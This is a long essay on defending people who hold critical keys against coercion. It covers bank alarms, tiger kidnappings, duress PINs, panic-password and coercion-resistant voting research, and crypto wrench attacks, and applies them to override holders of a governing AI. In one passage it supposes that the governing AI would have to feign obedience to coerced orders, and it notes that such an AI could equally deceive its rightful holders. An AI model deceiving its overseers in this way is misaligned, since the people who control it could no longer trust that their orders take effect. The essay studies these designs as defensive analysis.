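A bank's silent alarm is usually a button or foot switch under the counter, or a clip in the cash drawer that trips when a teller removes the last note. It alerts the police or a monitoring company. Many alarm keypads also accept a duress code in place of the normal one.

A time-delay safe gives the police time to answer that call. Entering a valid combination starts a timer, and nobody can open the safe until it runs out. Someone must then enter the combination again within a few minutes, or the safe stays locked. Unlike a time lock, the delay works during business hours, when armed robbers come in from the street and want to leave quickly.

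How long the delay should be depends on how quickly police arrive. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) quotes American figures for 2006, when police reached 26.4% of reported robberies within five minutes and another 38.9% within six to ten. If they answered silent alarms at the same pace, a five-minute delay would hold robbers until police came about a quarter of the time, and a ten-minute delay about two-thirds of the time. This assumes that someone raises the alarm when the timer starts and that the robbers stay.

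The safe's time delay gives almost no protection by itself against a tiger kidnapping, because the coerced employee can start the timer at any point and has a normal reason to be standing next to the safe. McMullan and Ward, for example, were in the bank for more than seven hours.

### Why nobody pressed the alarm

An employee who cares far more about the hostage than about the bank's money will raise the alarm only if he believes that doing so makes the captors less likely to harm the hostage.

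A competent gang keeps *r* low and makes *t* look high. IFSEC Insider reports that tiger kidnappers do not usually kill their victims, so an employee who obeys can reasonably expect to get his family back. The gang tells him that any alarm means death, and a trial run suggests that he is being watched. As at a nuclear site, an alarm would send help to the workplace and not to the hostage, and the employee often doesn't know where the hostage is. He may therefore choose not to use even an excellent alarm. The 14 workers at Tonbridge also had guns pointed at them, so their own lives were at risk too.

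Before using a silent alarm, the employee has to believe that the people who receive it can find the hostage, or at least that nothing they do will show the captors that he has called. Better buttons or more training in how to press them would not give him that confidence. Override holders would need the same confidence before using a duress signal.

IFSEC Insider's preferred remedy is to put the second person at another site, where one or two controllers must approve the opening, and to give staff a clear procedure for signalling duress. The article also advises that guards report to their own company rather than the site's manager, so that a coerced manager can't order them to stand aside. That might have helped in Belfast, where the guards had little reason to question an assistant manager taking out the rubbish.

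A remote controller is harder to find and, if not also held captive, can refuse or delay without a gun nearby. But the controller sees less than a colleague in the same room would, and might be easier to fool for someone who acts convincingly. Distance alone doesn't stop a gang, since the one in Belfast held two households 20 miles apart and knew the rota. The gang must also be unable to find out who the controller will be.

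### What the numbers can show

Statistics on tiger kidnapping are too poor to show how much any of these measures helped. Tiger kidnapping is not a legally defined crime, and police may record a case as robbery, kidnapping or both. IFSEC Insider, citing Control Risks, gives seven actual cases in the United Kingdom in 2001 and 20 in 2006, and calls this an increase of 100%, although it is 186%. StrategicRisk, also citing Control Risks, puts the rise from 2003 to 2006 at 300%. If both figures are right, there were only five cases in 2003. The Irish Times' *Latest in string of similar 'tiger' robberies* reports 37 in 2003 in Northern Ireland alone, and a total in the low forties for 2004. The UK count must have left out Northern Ireland or used a much narrower definition.

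Failed attempts are even harder to count, because gangs abandon many of them while still watching the victim, and nobody may ever find out. IFSEC Insider describes several cases in which robbers forced an employee to describe the security system, then went in without him. These attempts mostly failed, because the robbers often couldn't turn off the alarms or open the safes.

This is modest evidence that a bank can make it hard for an employee to pass on what he knows. That doesn't protect the employee, because the robbers' obvious response is to force him to carry out the theft himself.

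### The emergency PIN

Robbers can also force customers to withdraw money from cash machines, which is the same problem on a smaller scale. In 1986 Mario Biaggi, a former police officer in the US Congress, proposed giving customers a duress code. The best-known version is the reverse PIN, which Joseph Zingher patented in 1998. A customer whose PIN is 1234 types 4321, and the machine pays out as usual while sending the customer's name and location to an alarm company. Zingher used other rules for PINs that read the same backwards, under which 2222 became 3333 and 4334 became 3443. With a rival product, ATMOnGuard, the customer typed an extra digit after the PIN to show whether the withdrawal was normal or forced.

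Banks did not want either product. Zingher offered Kansas banks a free trial of his, and they declined. Illinois considered making reverse PINs compulsory, then passed a law that only allowed them, and bills in Kansas and Georgia failed. In 2009 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to find out whether emergency PINs and alarm buttons on cash machines would be worth the cost.

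The commission's staff could not do the study Congress had asked for, because no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN and nobody kept suitable records of the crimes it might prevent. They relied on earlier inquiries and on what banks, manufacturers and inventors told them, and found several reasons for doubt:

- Most robberies at cash machines seem to happen after the customer has taken the money, when it is too late to type a code. If emergency PINs became common, more robbers could wait until then.
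- A frightened customer might not manage to reverse a PIN, which at Bank of America can have up to 12 digits.
- A robber needs to stay only briefly, so the police would often arrive too late.
- A robber who saw a customer fumbling might suspect a trick and become violent.

Banks emphasized the last danger most. Wells Fargo said that customers were safest if they complied. The staff found no evidence either way on whether emergency PINs would get people hurt, since nobody had tried them. Estimates of the cost were just as uncertain. Zingher put it at $25 a machine, or about $10 million nationwide, while regulators in Illinois expected to need at least $7.5 million for the machines they supervised, before any programming.

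The staff concluded that the benefits might not exceed the costs, and that the evidence allowed no firm verdict. Their doubts apply most to a quick street robbery and less to what the inventors called express kidnapping, in which criminals drive a captive from one machine to the next. The victim then has to use a machine under duress, and the police have longer to respond. But the code would still work only if the captors didn't recognise it, and computer scientists were already finding weaknesses in schemes with only two passwords.

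Emergency PINs never caught on. Years later, the manufacturer Diebold Nixdorf told the television station 10TV that it knew of no cash machine that had one. Many people nevertheless believe that typing a PIN backwards summons the police, a claim that PolitiFact (2019) rated false. A customer who trusted the rumour would expect help without having alerted anyone.

In the early 1990s Wells Fargo tried alarm buttons on several cash machines in Oakland, California, at the request of the police. In less than six months the machines produced 500 alarms, all false, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons. In Sharon Hill, Pennsylvania, most people who pressed the button thought it would call customer service. Even the manufacturer advised customers not to press it until the robber had gone, because he would see them do it.

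An emergency PIN is harder to enter by accident than a button, but most alarms would probably still be false, as with SOE's security checks. Regulators in Illinois estimated that there was about one crime for every 3.5 million transactions. If customers entered the emergency PIN by mistake once in every 100,000 transactions, police would receive about 35 false alarms for every crime, even if every victim used it. The Oakland manufacturer later changed its button to work only after a customer had inserted a card, and said this greatly reduced false alarms.

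## 2005 to 2026: computer scientists test duress codes and coercion resistance

An emergency PIN has another weakness. A robber who knows about it can make the customer use the cash machine twice, with a different PIN each time, one of which must be real. In 2008 Clark and Hengartner, two computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, worked out in *Panic Passwords* when this trick succeeds and how to stop it. They found hardly any published research on duress codes, although burglar alarms already used them.

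Their analysis has three parties: a user, a receiver who checks the user's code, and an attacker who forces the user to log in. They take the receiver to be honest, and assume that the attacker has four advantages:

- He knows how the system works, though not the user's codes.
- He can see what the user types, or make the user reveal a code and type it himself.
- He can make the user log in again with a different code, unless the system prevents it.
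- He can make the user write down several codes and pick one at random, so that the user can't steer him towards a harmless one.

Whether a duress code works depends on what the attacker needs. An intruder who forces an employee to switch off an office alarm needs to prevent any call to the police. If the employee has one real code and one duress code, making him type both guarantees the call. The intruder's best option is to demand both codes and pick one at random, which gives him an even chance of avoiding the call. Clark and Hengartner thought the remaining risk of arrest would probably be enough to deter him.

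The same two codes fail at a cash machine that pays out marked notes when the customer enters the duress code. A robber who expects to be gone before the police arrive doesn't mind setting off an alarm, as long as he leaves with some unmarked notes. He makes the customer withdraw cash once with each code, so one batch must be unmarked, and he can find out later which it is.

An override that quietly discarded any order carrying a duress code would fail in the same way, because the attacker could make the holder give the order twice. The receivers could instead let one duress code cancel all orders from that holder until colleagues had seen him in person. An attacker who wanted to force a revision would then gain nothing from repetition. But this rule would help an attacker who wanted to prevent a stop order, because a single duress code would block all of the holder's orders.

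### Locks and random picks

Clark and Hengartner's cash-machine scheme, 2P-lock, still uses two codes. The customer can log in repeatedly with the same code, but if the machine receives two different codes within a set period, it locks the account for longer than the robber can safely stay. It has to do this whichever code came first. If only the duress code triggered the lock, the robber could force the customer to give the real code by threatening punishment if the account locked.

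The scheme fails if the attacker knows that the user has just logged in freely. Because the system has recently received the real code, any code that locks the account must be the duress code.

Nor does locking prevent a random pick. If a user has one real code and *m* duress codes, an attacker who knows the design can demand all *m* + 1 and draw one. His chance of drawing the real code is

1/(*m* + 1).

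One duress code leaves the attacker a 50% chance of success, four leave him 20% and nine leave him 10%. A holder would have to remember 99 to bring the chance down to 1%. Even that may make an attack worthwhile when the prize is control of a country.

Duress codes work much better when combined with threshold control. If an order needs codes from five holders and one duress code is enough to void it, the attacker must draw the real code from all five. His chance of doing so is 1 in 32 if each holder has one duress code as well as the real one, and 1 in 100,000 if each has nine. These figures are for a single attempt. If each holder has only one duress code, an attacker who can see that an order has failed and start again can try every combination in at most 32 attempts, unless somebody answers the alarm first.

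### Attackers who can wait

Clark and Hengartner call an attacker persistent if no deadline forces him to leave. They had in mind an employer or partner who pressures someone over a vote, and expected such people to be less threatening than a robber. But a gang that can hold a family for weeks is both persistent and violent.

A persistent attacker can get around 2P-lock by entering one code, waiting out the set period, and entering another. With ten codes and a period of one day, he would reach the real one within ten days. He can also lock the account on purpose, which could keep a holder from giving a stop order.

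Clark and Hengartner give the user more duress codes than anyone could work through. The crudest version treats everything except the real password as a duress code. But a user who mistypes the password then signals duress without knowing it, because the system has to respond as if nothing were wrong. According to Clark and Hengartner, some American government agencies used a password followed by a PIN, and the right password with a wrong PIN signalled duress. Mistyping the PIN causes the same problem, and a coerced user has to reveal the real password to signal duress.

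Their preferred scheme, 5-Dictionary, uses five dictionary words as the real password. Any other five dictionary words signal duress, and anything else produces an error message. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows 25,000⁵, or about 10²², possible passwords. A typo will often turn a word into a non-word, so the system can ask the user to try again, although Clark and Hengartner had no data on how often this happens. A similar scheme, 5-Click, uses points on five pictures instead of words.

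A random pick no longer helps the attacker, because nobody can write out a complete list of codes, and the user can leave the real one off any partial list. But a patient attacker still has other options:

- He can force the user to reset the password, if the system allows resets from a distance. Clark and Hengartner saw no alternative for serious uses to creating and resetting passwords in person, somewhere free of coercion.
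- He can watch the user log in normally before the kidnapping, and so learn the real code.
- If the system answers a duress code with false information, he can demand several logins and compare the answers. Two different answers mean that at least one is false, so the system would need an almost endless supply of convincing lies.

A coercer can also check whether the order has taken effect. Computer scientists have done more to prevent this in voting than in any other field.

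### Votes that don't count

A voter at home has no polling booth to keep an attacker out. Early online voting schemes tried to prevent voters from proving how they had voted. This did not stop an attacker from ordering them to abstain, making them submit a random ballot, or taking their voting keys and voting for them. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), designed a scheme against all of these attacks. It works as follows:

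1. At registration, out of any attacker's reach, each voter receives a secret credential, a kind of long password. The registrar publishes an encrypted copy next to the voter's name.
2. The voter sends an encrypted vote and an encrypted credential to a public board, through a channel that hides who sent them.
3. Several officials, acting together, shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credentials with the published list, without revealing any of them.
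4. They discard ballots whose credentials match nothing on the list and count the rest. Nobody learns whose ballots they discarded.

A coerced voter gives the attacker a fake credential that looks valid to him. The board accepts ballots that use it, but officials discard them before the count. The voter can vote with her real credential when she is next alone. The attacker learns how many ballots the officials discarded, so the officials or anyone else can post some invalid ballots to hide the coerced one.

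Juels and colleagues defined coercion resistance with a game. A coin toss decides whether the targeted voter hands over a fake credential and votes anyway, or hands over the real one and doesn't vote. The attacker, who can post ballots and see everything on the board, has to guess which happened. Let *S* be his chance of guessing correctly, and *S*₀ the chance for an attacker who sees only the final totals. The scheme is coercion-resistant if the difference

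|*S* − *S*₀|

is negligible, which means that the attacker learns almost nothing beyond the election result.

The officials' work grows with the square of the number of voters, so the scheme was practical only for small elections, but it could easily handle seven override holders. More seriously, Juels and colleagues assumed an attacker who works from a distance and doesn't watch the voter all the time, whereas a kidnapped holder might never be alone. He could still spoil a coerced order by giving a fake credential, but he would have no chance to give a genuine one.

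Producing a fake credential also takes a computer. *Selections* (Clark and Hengartner, 2012) describes a later voting system in which the voter registers a password in person, such as five dictionary words, and can make up a fake one on the spot while the attacker watches.

### A secret agreed beforehand

Other researchers looked for defenses that don't require voters to store and hide a secret. Estonia lets people vote online more than once and replaces earlier votes with later ones, so a coerced voter can vote again. An attacker can defeat this by staying with the voter until voting ends.

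Loki, a 2024 design, tried to solve the problem by including in each ballot an encrypted list of which earlier ballots the voter had cast freely. A coerced voter would give the attacker a wrong list, and the voting server would disregard any ballot cast with it. But *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) showed that an attacker could guess the list by casting one ballot for each possibility. Most people vote only once, so there are few possibilities. Using figures from Estonia's 2021 local elections, Qiao and colleagues calculated that an attacker with time to cast three ballots would succeed at least 80% of the time.

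They also proved that no voting scheme in a large class, which includes all the well-known designs, can protect voters from coercion right up to the deadline unless voters and officials have agreed on a shared secret beforehand. This is a strong argument for setting up an override holder's duress codes before the holder takes office, when attackers have less reason to be watching.

### What the attacker can check

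Even a perfect voting scheme protects coerced voters only while the attacker is unsure how everyone else will behave, because the result itself can reveal whether a victim obeyed. Juels and colleagues describe an attacker who orders one person not to vote and knows that all 100 others will. If the total is 101, he knows that his victim disobeyed. They also excluded write-in votes, because an attacker could order a voter to write in a random string of letters and then look for it in the published results.

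A discarded vote usually goes unnoticed because one vote rarely decides an election. But an override has few holders and a visible result. Suppose an attacker coerces five of seven holders, just enough to pass a revision. If one of them uses a fake credential, the revision fails. The attacker can't tell which of the five deceived him, but he knows somebody did, and he may punish all five families.

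To protect the people who can override it as well as a voting scheme protects voters, the governing AI would have to act as if a coerced order had taken effect. It might manage this if the order changed little. But if the attacker had demanded control of the police, a convincing pretence would mean letting him give the police orders. An AI that could feign obedience to a kidnapper could also feign obedience to the rightful holders, who would never know whether their own orders had worked. Pretence is much easier before an order is due to take effect, because until then a genuine order and a discarded one can look alike.

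American lawyers have argued over a similar problem in criminal cases, because some encryption programs accept a duress password that opens a harmless set of files. A Massachusetts court that ordered a defendant to unlock his computers told him not to enter a fake password. Cohen, Scheffler and Varia (2022), in *Can the Government Compel Decryption?*, argue that such an order is proper only if the government can check which password the defendant used, because the constitutional protection against self-incrimination forbids relying on his honesty. If investigators already know the names of some files, for example, they can demand a password that reveals them. A kidnapper has the same practical difficulty in telling whether his victim has used a duress code. The easier it is to see the effects of a coerced order to the superintelligence, the less a duress code can hide from him.

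### Fake credentials in a Boston park

Most of this work is mathematical and provides little evidence on whether ordinary people can use fake credentials correctly. *E-Vote Your Conscience* tested this with 150 people in a suburban park in Boston. They registered at a mock government kiosk, printed paper credentials, marked them with a pen to tell them apart, and cast a mock vote on a phone. The researchers told 120 of the participants about fake credentials, and 96% of that group understood what the fake credentials were for.

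Of the 92 people who made at least one fake credential, nine failed to vote with the real one. One had thrown it away. The other eight had clearly marked their real credentials, and the researchers didn't find out why they failed to use them. They suggested that some may have forgotten, been distracted, or even treated the researcher as a possible coercer. Of all 150 participants, 83% completed registration and voting without help and used the right credential.

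A few lost votes may not change an election's result, but a single mistake could block an emergency stop order. If each of five holders had a 10% chance of accidentally using a fake credential, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them did, and the receivers would secretly discard a genuine order. Trained holders would presumably make fewer mistakes than people who stopped in a park for a half-hour study.

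For two groups of 30, the researchers rigged the kiosk to issue a fake credential instead of the real one. Only 10% of the first group reported it to the researcher, compared with 47% of the second group, who had watched a video warning about hacked kiosks.

Somebody who controlled the issuing of override codes could prevent an override without kidnapping anyone, by giving the holders only duress codes so that all their genuine orders would fail. The holders could guard against this by asking for proof that an order had counted, but an attacker could demand to see the same proof. Clark and Hengartner noticed this conflict in online voting in 2008 and left it unsolved.

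### Would a frightened person remember the code?

*E-Vote Your Conscience* also reports an earlier study by Neto and colleagues, who had 80 students and other university members vote with real and fake credentials. Everyone succeeded when the credential came on a memory stick or by email, and 85% succeeded when they had to set their own password. In another study it cites, 20 people tried to log in a week after choosing their codes. One failed with pictures, six with passwords and seven with PINs.

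The volunteers were calm and nobody's life was at stake, so the failure rates are probably lower than they would be among hostages. Jeremiah Denton and Huub Lauwers remembered their signals in captivity, but their cases may be unrepresentative, because prisoners who forget a signal rarely become well known.

Under 5-Dictionary, a frightened holder can signal duress with almost any five dictionary words, so he has no duress code to remember. He must still remember the real password, which he needs most in an emergency, when he may also be frightened. If he mistakenly replaces one word with another from the dictionary, the system will treat a genuine stop order as a coerced one. Memory errors therefore do more to block genuine orders than to let forced ones through.

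People seem to like the idea of using duress codes when the stakes are high. *The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) surveyed 281 people, who saw a use for duress passwords in critical institutions, where a successful attack could do great harm, and in personal accounts such as banking. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether the codes would work. *Voting Under Pressure* (2025) found that people's confidence in methods of resisting coercion in online voting depended partly on how easy the methods were to use and on the voter's own skills.

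### Passwords that nobody can reveal

In 2012 Hristo Bojinov of Stanford University and colleagues tried to create a password that a victim could not reveal. They used implicit learning, in which people pick up a pattern without being aware of it. Owano (2012), in *Neuroscience joins cryptography*, compares it to riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how.

The user trains by playing a computer game with a secret sequence hidden in it. To log in, the user plays again, and the system checks their performance for signs of the training. Bojinov's team tested this on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. They reported that participants could still log in some time later but could not reconstruct the sequence or even recognise short fragments of it.

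*Using procedural memory to thwart “rubber-hose cryptanalysis”*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong from the same year, returns to the problem that an attacker can force a login just by making the victim play the game. (Rubber-hose cryptanalysis means breaking a code by beating the key out of someone.) One commenter replied that the attacker would need the victim alive, in reasonable health and at the right machine. Another answered that the attacker could set up a copy of the login system in the victim's cell.

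A third compared the likely result to carjacking, which became more common in the 1990s as parked cars became harder to steal. Better locks similarly led burglars to kidnap bank cashiers. If override holders could log in only at a guarded site, the gang couldn't use a copy in a cell, but tiger kidnapping would still work. If holders could forget the sequence, they would need another way to log in, and attackers would try that first.

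### Reading fear from the body

*Chill-Pass* describes a login system designed to fail when the user is coerced. The user registers by listening to a minute of music that gives them "chills", the shiver some people feel at a favourite passage, while sensors record their heart rate and brain waves. To log in, they listen to it again, and the system compares the new readings with the old ones. The researchers expected fear to distort a coerced user's readings enough to make the login fail.

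They tested five students aged 18 to 25, who wore a consumer headset and a heart-rate watch. Each student listened to a piece they had chosen, a piece another student had chosen, a piece that everyone heard and a piece that nobody else heard. From 100 samples, the system identified people with over 90% accuracy. The experiment tested only whether the system could tell calm listeners apart, so the claim about fear rested on other research into how stress affects the body.

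Five students are too few to establish a reliable error rate, and an error rate near 10% would be far too high for an override. Illness, tiredness or the stress of a genuine emergency might also change the readings. Even if the stress detector were perfect, the attacker would see that the login had failed and might blame the victim.

The victim would be safer if the system appeared to accept the login and secretly alerted somebody. This would work like a duress code that the user doesn't have to remember or decide to use. Coerced bank employees could decide not to raise the alarm, but a stress detector would take that choice away. Defenders might want this, but a parent who didn't trust the police to rescue their child would have good reason to refuse the job.

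The *Chill-Pass* researchers also hoped that stress readings could expose insiders who falsely claimed to have been coerced. Such a test might have helped police investigating the Northern Bank robbery, but an accomplice would probably also be nervous during a robbery.

### Calling for help through an ordinary website

A holder whose family is held hostage elsewhere may still have his own phone or computer, though the attackers may be monitoring it. *Ask for Alice* (Imanda and Rasmussen, 2023) presents a distress signal for this situation, based on British schemes in which someone in danger can ask staff for "Angela" in a bar or "Ani" in a pharmacy.

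When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, it first sends a random number. *Ask for Alice* replaces part of it with an encrypted call for help, which looks just as random. The user enrols beforehand and chooses participating websites that they would normally visit. If the user signals distress, the website detects the message and forwards it to a trusted centre that already has the user's details.

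Imanda and Rasmussen model an attacker who can see the user's screen, control the network and read everything that passes over the user's secure connections. He can't read the secret keys inside the user's device, and he wasn't present when the user enrolled. They prove that such an attacker can't tell a series of connections containing one distress call from a series containing none. The proof doesn't cover attackers who study the timing of connections or work with a participating website.

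In theory, a watched person can use this to send a signal that the captor can't recognise and the receiver is unlikely to mistake for an accident. The proof does not cover how the user triggers the signal, which Imanda and Rasmussen leave to future designers, and an attacker watching the screen might notice an unusual tap or click. The design also offers no defence against an attacker who takes the device away or blocks its connection, as the plotters at Foros did with Gorbachev's telephones.

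Imanda and Rasmussen also do not say what the centre should do when it receives a call. They let users choose in advance how to receive confirmation, which might have helped Lauwers. But, as with the banks' silent alarms, a father whose daughter had been kidnapped would also need to believe that somebody could find her if he called.

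## 2014 to 2026: violence against cryptocurrency owners, and what split keys and delays achieved

Cryptocurrency owners face the kind of captor that computer scientists have only modelled. A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is digital money whose transfers are recorded on a shared public ledger. The owner signs each transfer with a private key, a secret number too long to guess. Anyone who has the key can immediately send the whole sum anywhere in the world.

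The cryptography protecting cryptocurrency is strong enough that thieves have turned to the owners instead. Olejnik's *Physical attacks on crypto holders* points out that an attacker only has to force the victim to make a transfer, without breaking the system. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) adds that an owner who keeps the key at home has no bank to halt, slow or reverse the payment. According to *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026), a coerced transfer is technically valid and irreversible.

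Someone who could change a governing AI without anyone else's agreement would be in much the same position as a cryptocurrency owner, except that the owner can try to keep the fortune secret. The public would probably insist on knowing who held an override.

Security specialists call these crimes wrench attacks. The name comes from a web comic in which crooks can't break a laptop's encryption, so they plan to hit its owner with a $5 wrench until he tells them the password.

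### What happened in 105 attacks

The first comprehensive study was *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024). It drew on 146 news articles, posts from 37 online forums, and interviews with ten people, six of whom were victims or closely connected to one. After applying their definition, the researchers counted 105 attacks from the news between 2014 and October 2023, 11 from the interviews and three from the forums.

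Of the 105 attacks in the news, 70 succeeded, 29 failed and six had no reported outcome. Burglary was the main crime in 38 cases, kidnapping in 24, robbery in 23 and murder in six. The victims included people with advanced security knowledge.

Most of the failed attacks failed because the wallet was empty or because the victim gave false access details or refused to give in. Ordekian and colleagues also list cases where the police intervened or an exchange, a company that trades and stores cryptocurrency, stopped the transfer. Refusal and false details are poor defences, since the cashier at Northampton tried both before he gave in. Having an exchange stop the transfer is more promising because it doesn't depend on the victim's courage.

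An attacker's real chance of success may not be 70%, because many attacks go unreported. Interviewees had reported only two of their 11 attacks to the police. Some feared that a report would reveal them as cryptocurrency owners and attract more attackers, and others doubted that the police would take them seriously. Violent attacks are also more likely to make the news. The interviews included six cases of blackmail or verbal abuse without another crime, while the far larger set of news reports included only three. Standing threats may therefore be common even though they rarely appear in the statistics.

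Unreported cases could bias the record in either direction. An owner who satisfied a gang with a small payment has good reason not to tell anyone that more money exists, so some successful defences stay hidden, as do cases where a quiet threat got the attacker everything.

### How fast the attacks are increasing

Most of the recent figures come from companies that sell security services or software and so benefit when the danger looks serious. One of them, CertiK (2026), counted 52 verified attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the first half of 2025. Its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counted 72 in all of 2025 and 41 in 2024. *Violent crypto robberies soar* (Roberts, 2025) reports that a list kept by the early Bitcoin user Jameson Lopp had only 24 for 2024, so totals depend heavily on who is counting and when.

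France had 33 of the 52 attacks CertiK counted. The French interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, reported 77 kidnappings, extortions and attempts in the same six months. CertiK counts only cases it can verify from public sources, which probably explains much of the gap.

Nuñez compared the 77 with 45 in 2025. CertiK takes the 45 to cover only the first half of that year, while Bayard (2026), in *Crypto-kidnappings : la France annonce une contre-attaque plus ambitieuse*, takes it to cover the whole year. Bayard's reading fits better with the official total of 135 since 2023. If the first half of 2025 had 45 cases, only 13 would be left for 2023, 2024 and the second half of 2025. CertiK's own reports imply nine in the second half of 2025, which would leave four for 2023 and 2024. If Bayard is right, the rate in France more than tripled.

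A parliamentary question cited by Bossa (2026), in *135e affaire du genre : une mère et son fils séquestrés à Nice*, gives about 60 attacks in 2025 and 40 the year before. Together with the 77, these would already exceed 135, so they don't fit either reading.

CertiK also reports that home invasions rose from one in the first half of 2025 to 20 a year later. This probably exaggerates the change, because the 20 cases are 38% of CertiK's total, and burglaries were already 36% of the attacks that Ordekian and colleagues found up to 2023. Another firm, Chainalysis, found a gentler rise in share, from 26% in 2023 to 37% in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026). The single case in early 2025 is the outlier, perhaps because CertiK files each attack under one dominant category.

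CryptoPotato's *Crypto ‘Wrench Attacks’ Are Rising, And Getting More Violent* describes an analysis in which the total market value of cryptocurrency explained about 45% of the variation in reported violence. A rise in prices gives attackers more to steal from each victim, but it also attracts more owners, so the number of attacks can rise while the risk to each owner stays the same.

It is too early to say whether the increase continued after June 2026. CertiK's count for May and June was below the previous year's. In September, two men held a mother and son in Nice for an account worth $25,000. At the time, Bossa gave the national total as 135, the same figure Bayard had reported in July.

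### Relatives as leverage, and crews for hire

More than 40% of the French attacks in the first half of 2026 targeted a relative of the owner, according to Chainalysis figures in Infosecurity Magazine. CertiK explains that relatives are often easier to reach and that most owners will abandon their security rules when a loved one is in danger. In Toulon, would-be kidnappers targeted a schoolboy to put pressure on his older brother, who worked with cryptocurrency in Dubai. Bossa reports that the family had to move in a hurry after threats at their home.

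This resembles the tiger kidnapping of bank staff, except that the owner doesn't have to go to work to get the money. Near Le Mans in January 2026, five men held a couple and their three children at home for 40 minutes to get an access code, according to *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto et sept suspects* (Loupia, 2026). Police detained seven suspects that November.

The people who plan these attacks often don't carry them out. CertiK describes organisers who choose the victim and control the money, coordinators who recruit a crew, and young men who commit the violence for a fixed fee. Some of the crew act under threats to themselves or their families. In September 2026 French gendarmes arrested four people suspected of ordering attacks. Three of them had directed the network from their prison cells, according to *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux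 cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026).

Hiring others to carry out an attack weakens deterrence further, because the organiser is much less likely to be caught than the crew. The organiser may find attacks worthwhile even if most of them fail and the crews go to prison. A rich attacker who wanted an override could use the same arrangement and pay for several crews at once.

Cryptocurrency owners in France can call for help faster if they register with the police as being at risk, because they get a dedicated emergency contact. Bayard reports that 724people had registered. One victim in the Somme used the emergency number, and police caught the attackers within hours, which is good evidence that prior registration helps with arrests. But a family near Le Mans could have lost everything in 40 minutes, so help within hours might come too late to prevent a transfer.

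### Splitting a key

CertiK's main conclusion is that an owner who can move all their funds alone can be forced to do so. Its first remedy is threshold control, which requires a minimum number of keys or key shares to approve a transfer.

Secret sharing splits one key into pieces. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it:

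1. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*.
2. The three holders receive the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16.
3. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find its height at *x* = 0, which is the secret, 7.
4. A single holder learns nothing, because lines through one point can have any height at *x* = 0.

If the threshold is *k* holders, the owner uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine:

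*f*(*x*) = *S* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Here *S* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so *k* − 1 holders together learn nothing about *S*.

A split key is vulnerable when its holders use it, because the basic method requires them to reassemble it in one place. An attacker who controls that place gets the whole key and no longer needs the holders. If an override key worked this way, one legitimate order could expose the key used for all later orders.

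A multi-signature wallet avoids this because nobody assembles a master key. Each holder has a separate private key, and the ledger accepts a transfer only when enough holders have signed it. A related technique, multi-party computation, lets the holders' devices produce one joint signature without bringing the pieces of a key together.

The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* recommends requiring two signatures out of three or three out of five. An attacker would need to control two people in the smaller group, or three in the larger, whether to force an order or to block it.

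Either scheme should stop a robber who has one signer at gunpoint and can't reach another, but neither stops a gang that can seize enough signers. Both schemes also help little if a single owner keeps all the keys in different places, since that person can still fetch them. Even signers who haven't been captured may feel compelled to sign. An owner's brother would probably sign if kidnappers offered to release his niece in return. Override holders who knew each other's families might do the same, which is a reason to choose some holders who are strangers to one another.

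Ordekian and colleagues recommend multi-signature wallets partly because victims can say they are unable to pay. They also warn that such wallets are harder to set up and make it easier for owners to lose access to their money.

There is little direct evidence that split keys reduce harm. Neither Ordekian and colleagues nor CertiK sorts attacks by whether the victim had split keys, so their figures can't show whether owners who had them fared better.

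Insurers evidently see some value in split keys and delays. Roberts reports that the American company AnchorWatch persuaded Lloyd's of London to cover wrench attacks from November 2024, at a yearly cost starting at 0.55% of the bitcoin insured. Customers have to accept AnchorWatch as one of their signers, and may have to use time locks too. The price suggests that the insurers expect few successful thefts from these customers, but it isn't evidence of how often attackers will hurt someone who can't pay.

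### A delay that someone can cancel

A delayed-withdrawal vault releases money only after a fixed wait, during which the owner can cancel. *Bitcoin covenants unchained* (2020) sets out a basic version with two keys:

1. The owner deposits money under a rule that allows it to leave only by way of a waiting stage.
2. The owner asks to withdraw it, which moves the money to the waiting stage and starts the clock.
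3. Once the wait is over, the ordinary spending key can send the money on.
4. Until then, a separate recovery key can cancel the withdrawal.

A thief who also has the recovery key can take the money. A recursive vault guards against this by allowing the recovery key only to return the money to the vault, where the wait begins again. Even a thief with both keys can't take the money as long as the owner keeps returning it.

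But the thief can return it as well, whenever the owner tries to withdraw. What happens therefore depends on the owner's freedom as well as the keys:

| Attacker's position | Basic vault | Recursive vault |
|---|---|---|
| Has the spending key; owner is free | Owner cancels | Owner cancels |
| Has both keys; owner is free | Attacker can take the money | Each side can block the other |
| Has both keys and holds the owner until the wait ends | Attacker takes the money | Attacker takes the money |

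The last row is the one that matters against kidnappers, and the remedy is to give someone else the power to cancel. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) adds a "watchtower", an automatic monitor that checks for unauthorised withdrawals and can trigger an immediate transfer to an offline recovery wallet. This works well against a hacker, but under coercion the owner orders the withdrawal, so the watchtower would need some other sign that it was wrong, such as a breach of a rule that large withdrawals need a week's notice.

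The design also lets owners divide their money among many vaults, which limits what one theft can take. Owners can choose the length of each wait. A longer wait is safer but also delays the owner's own access to the money.

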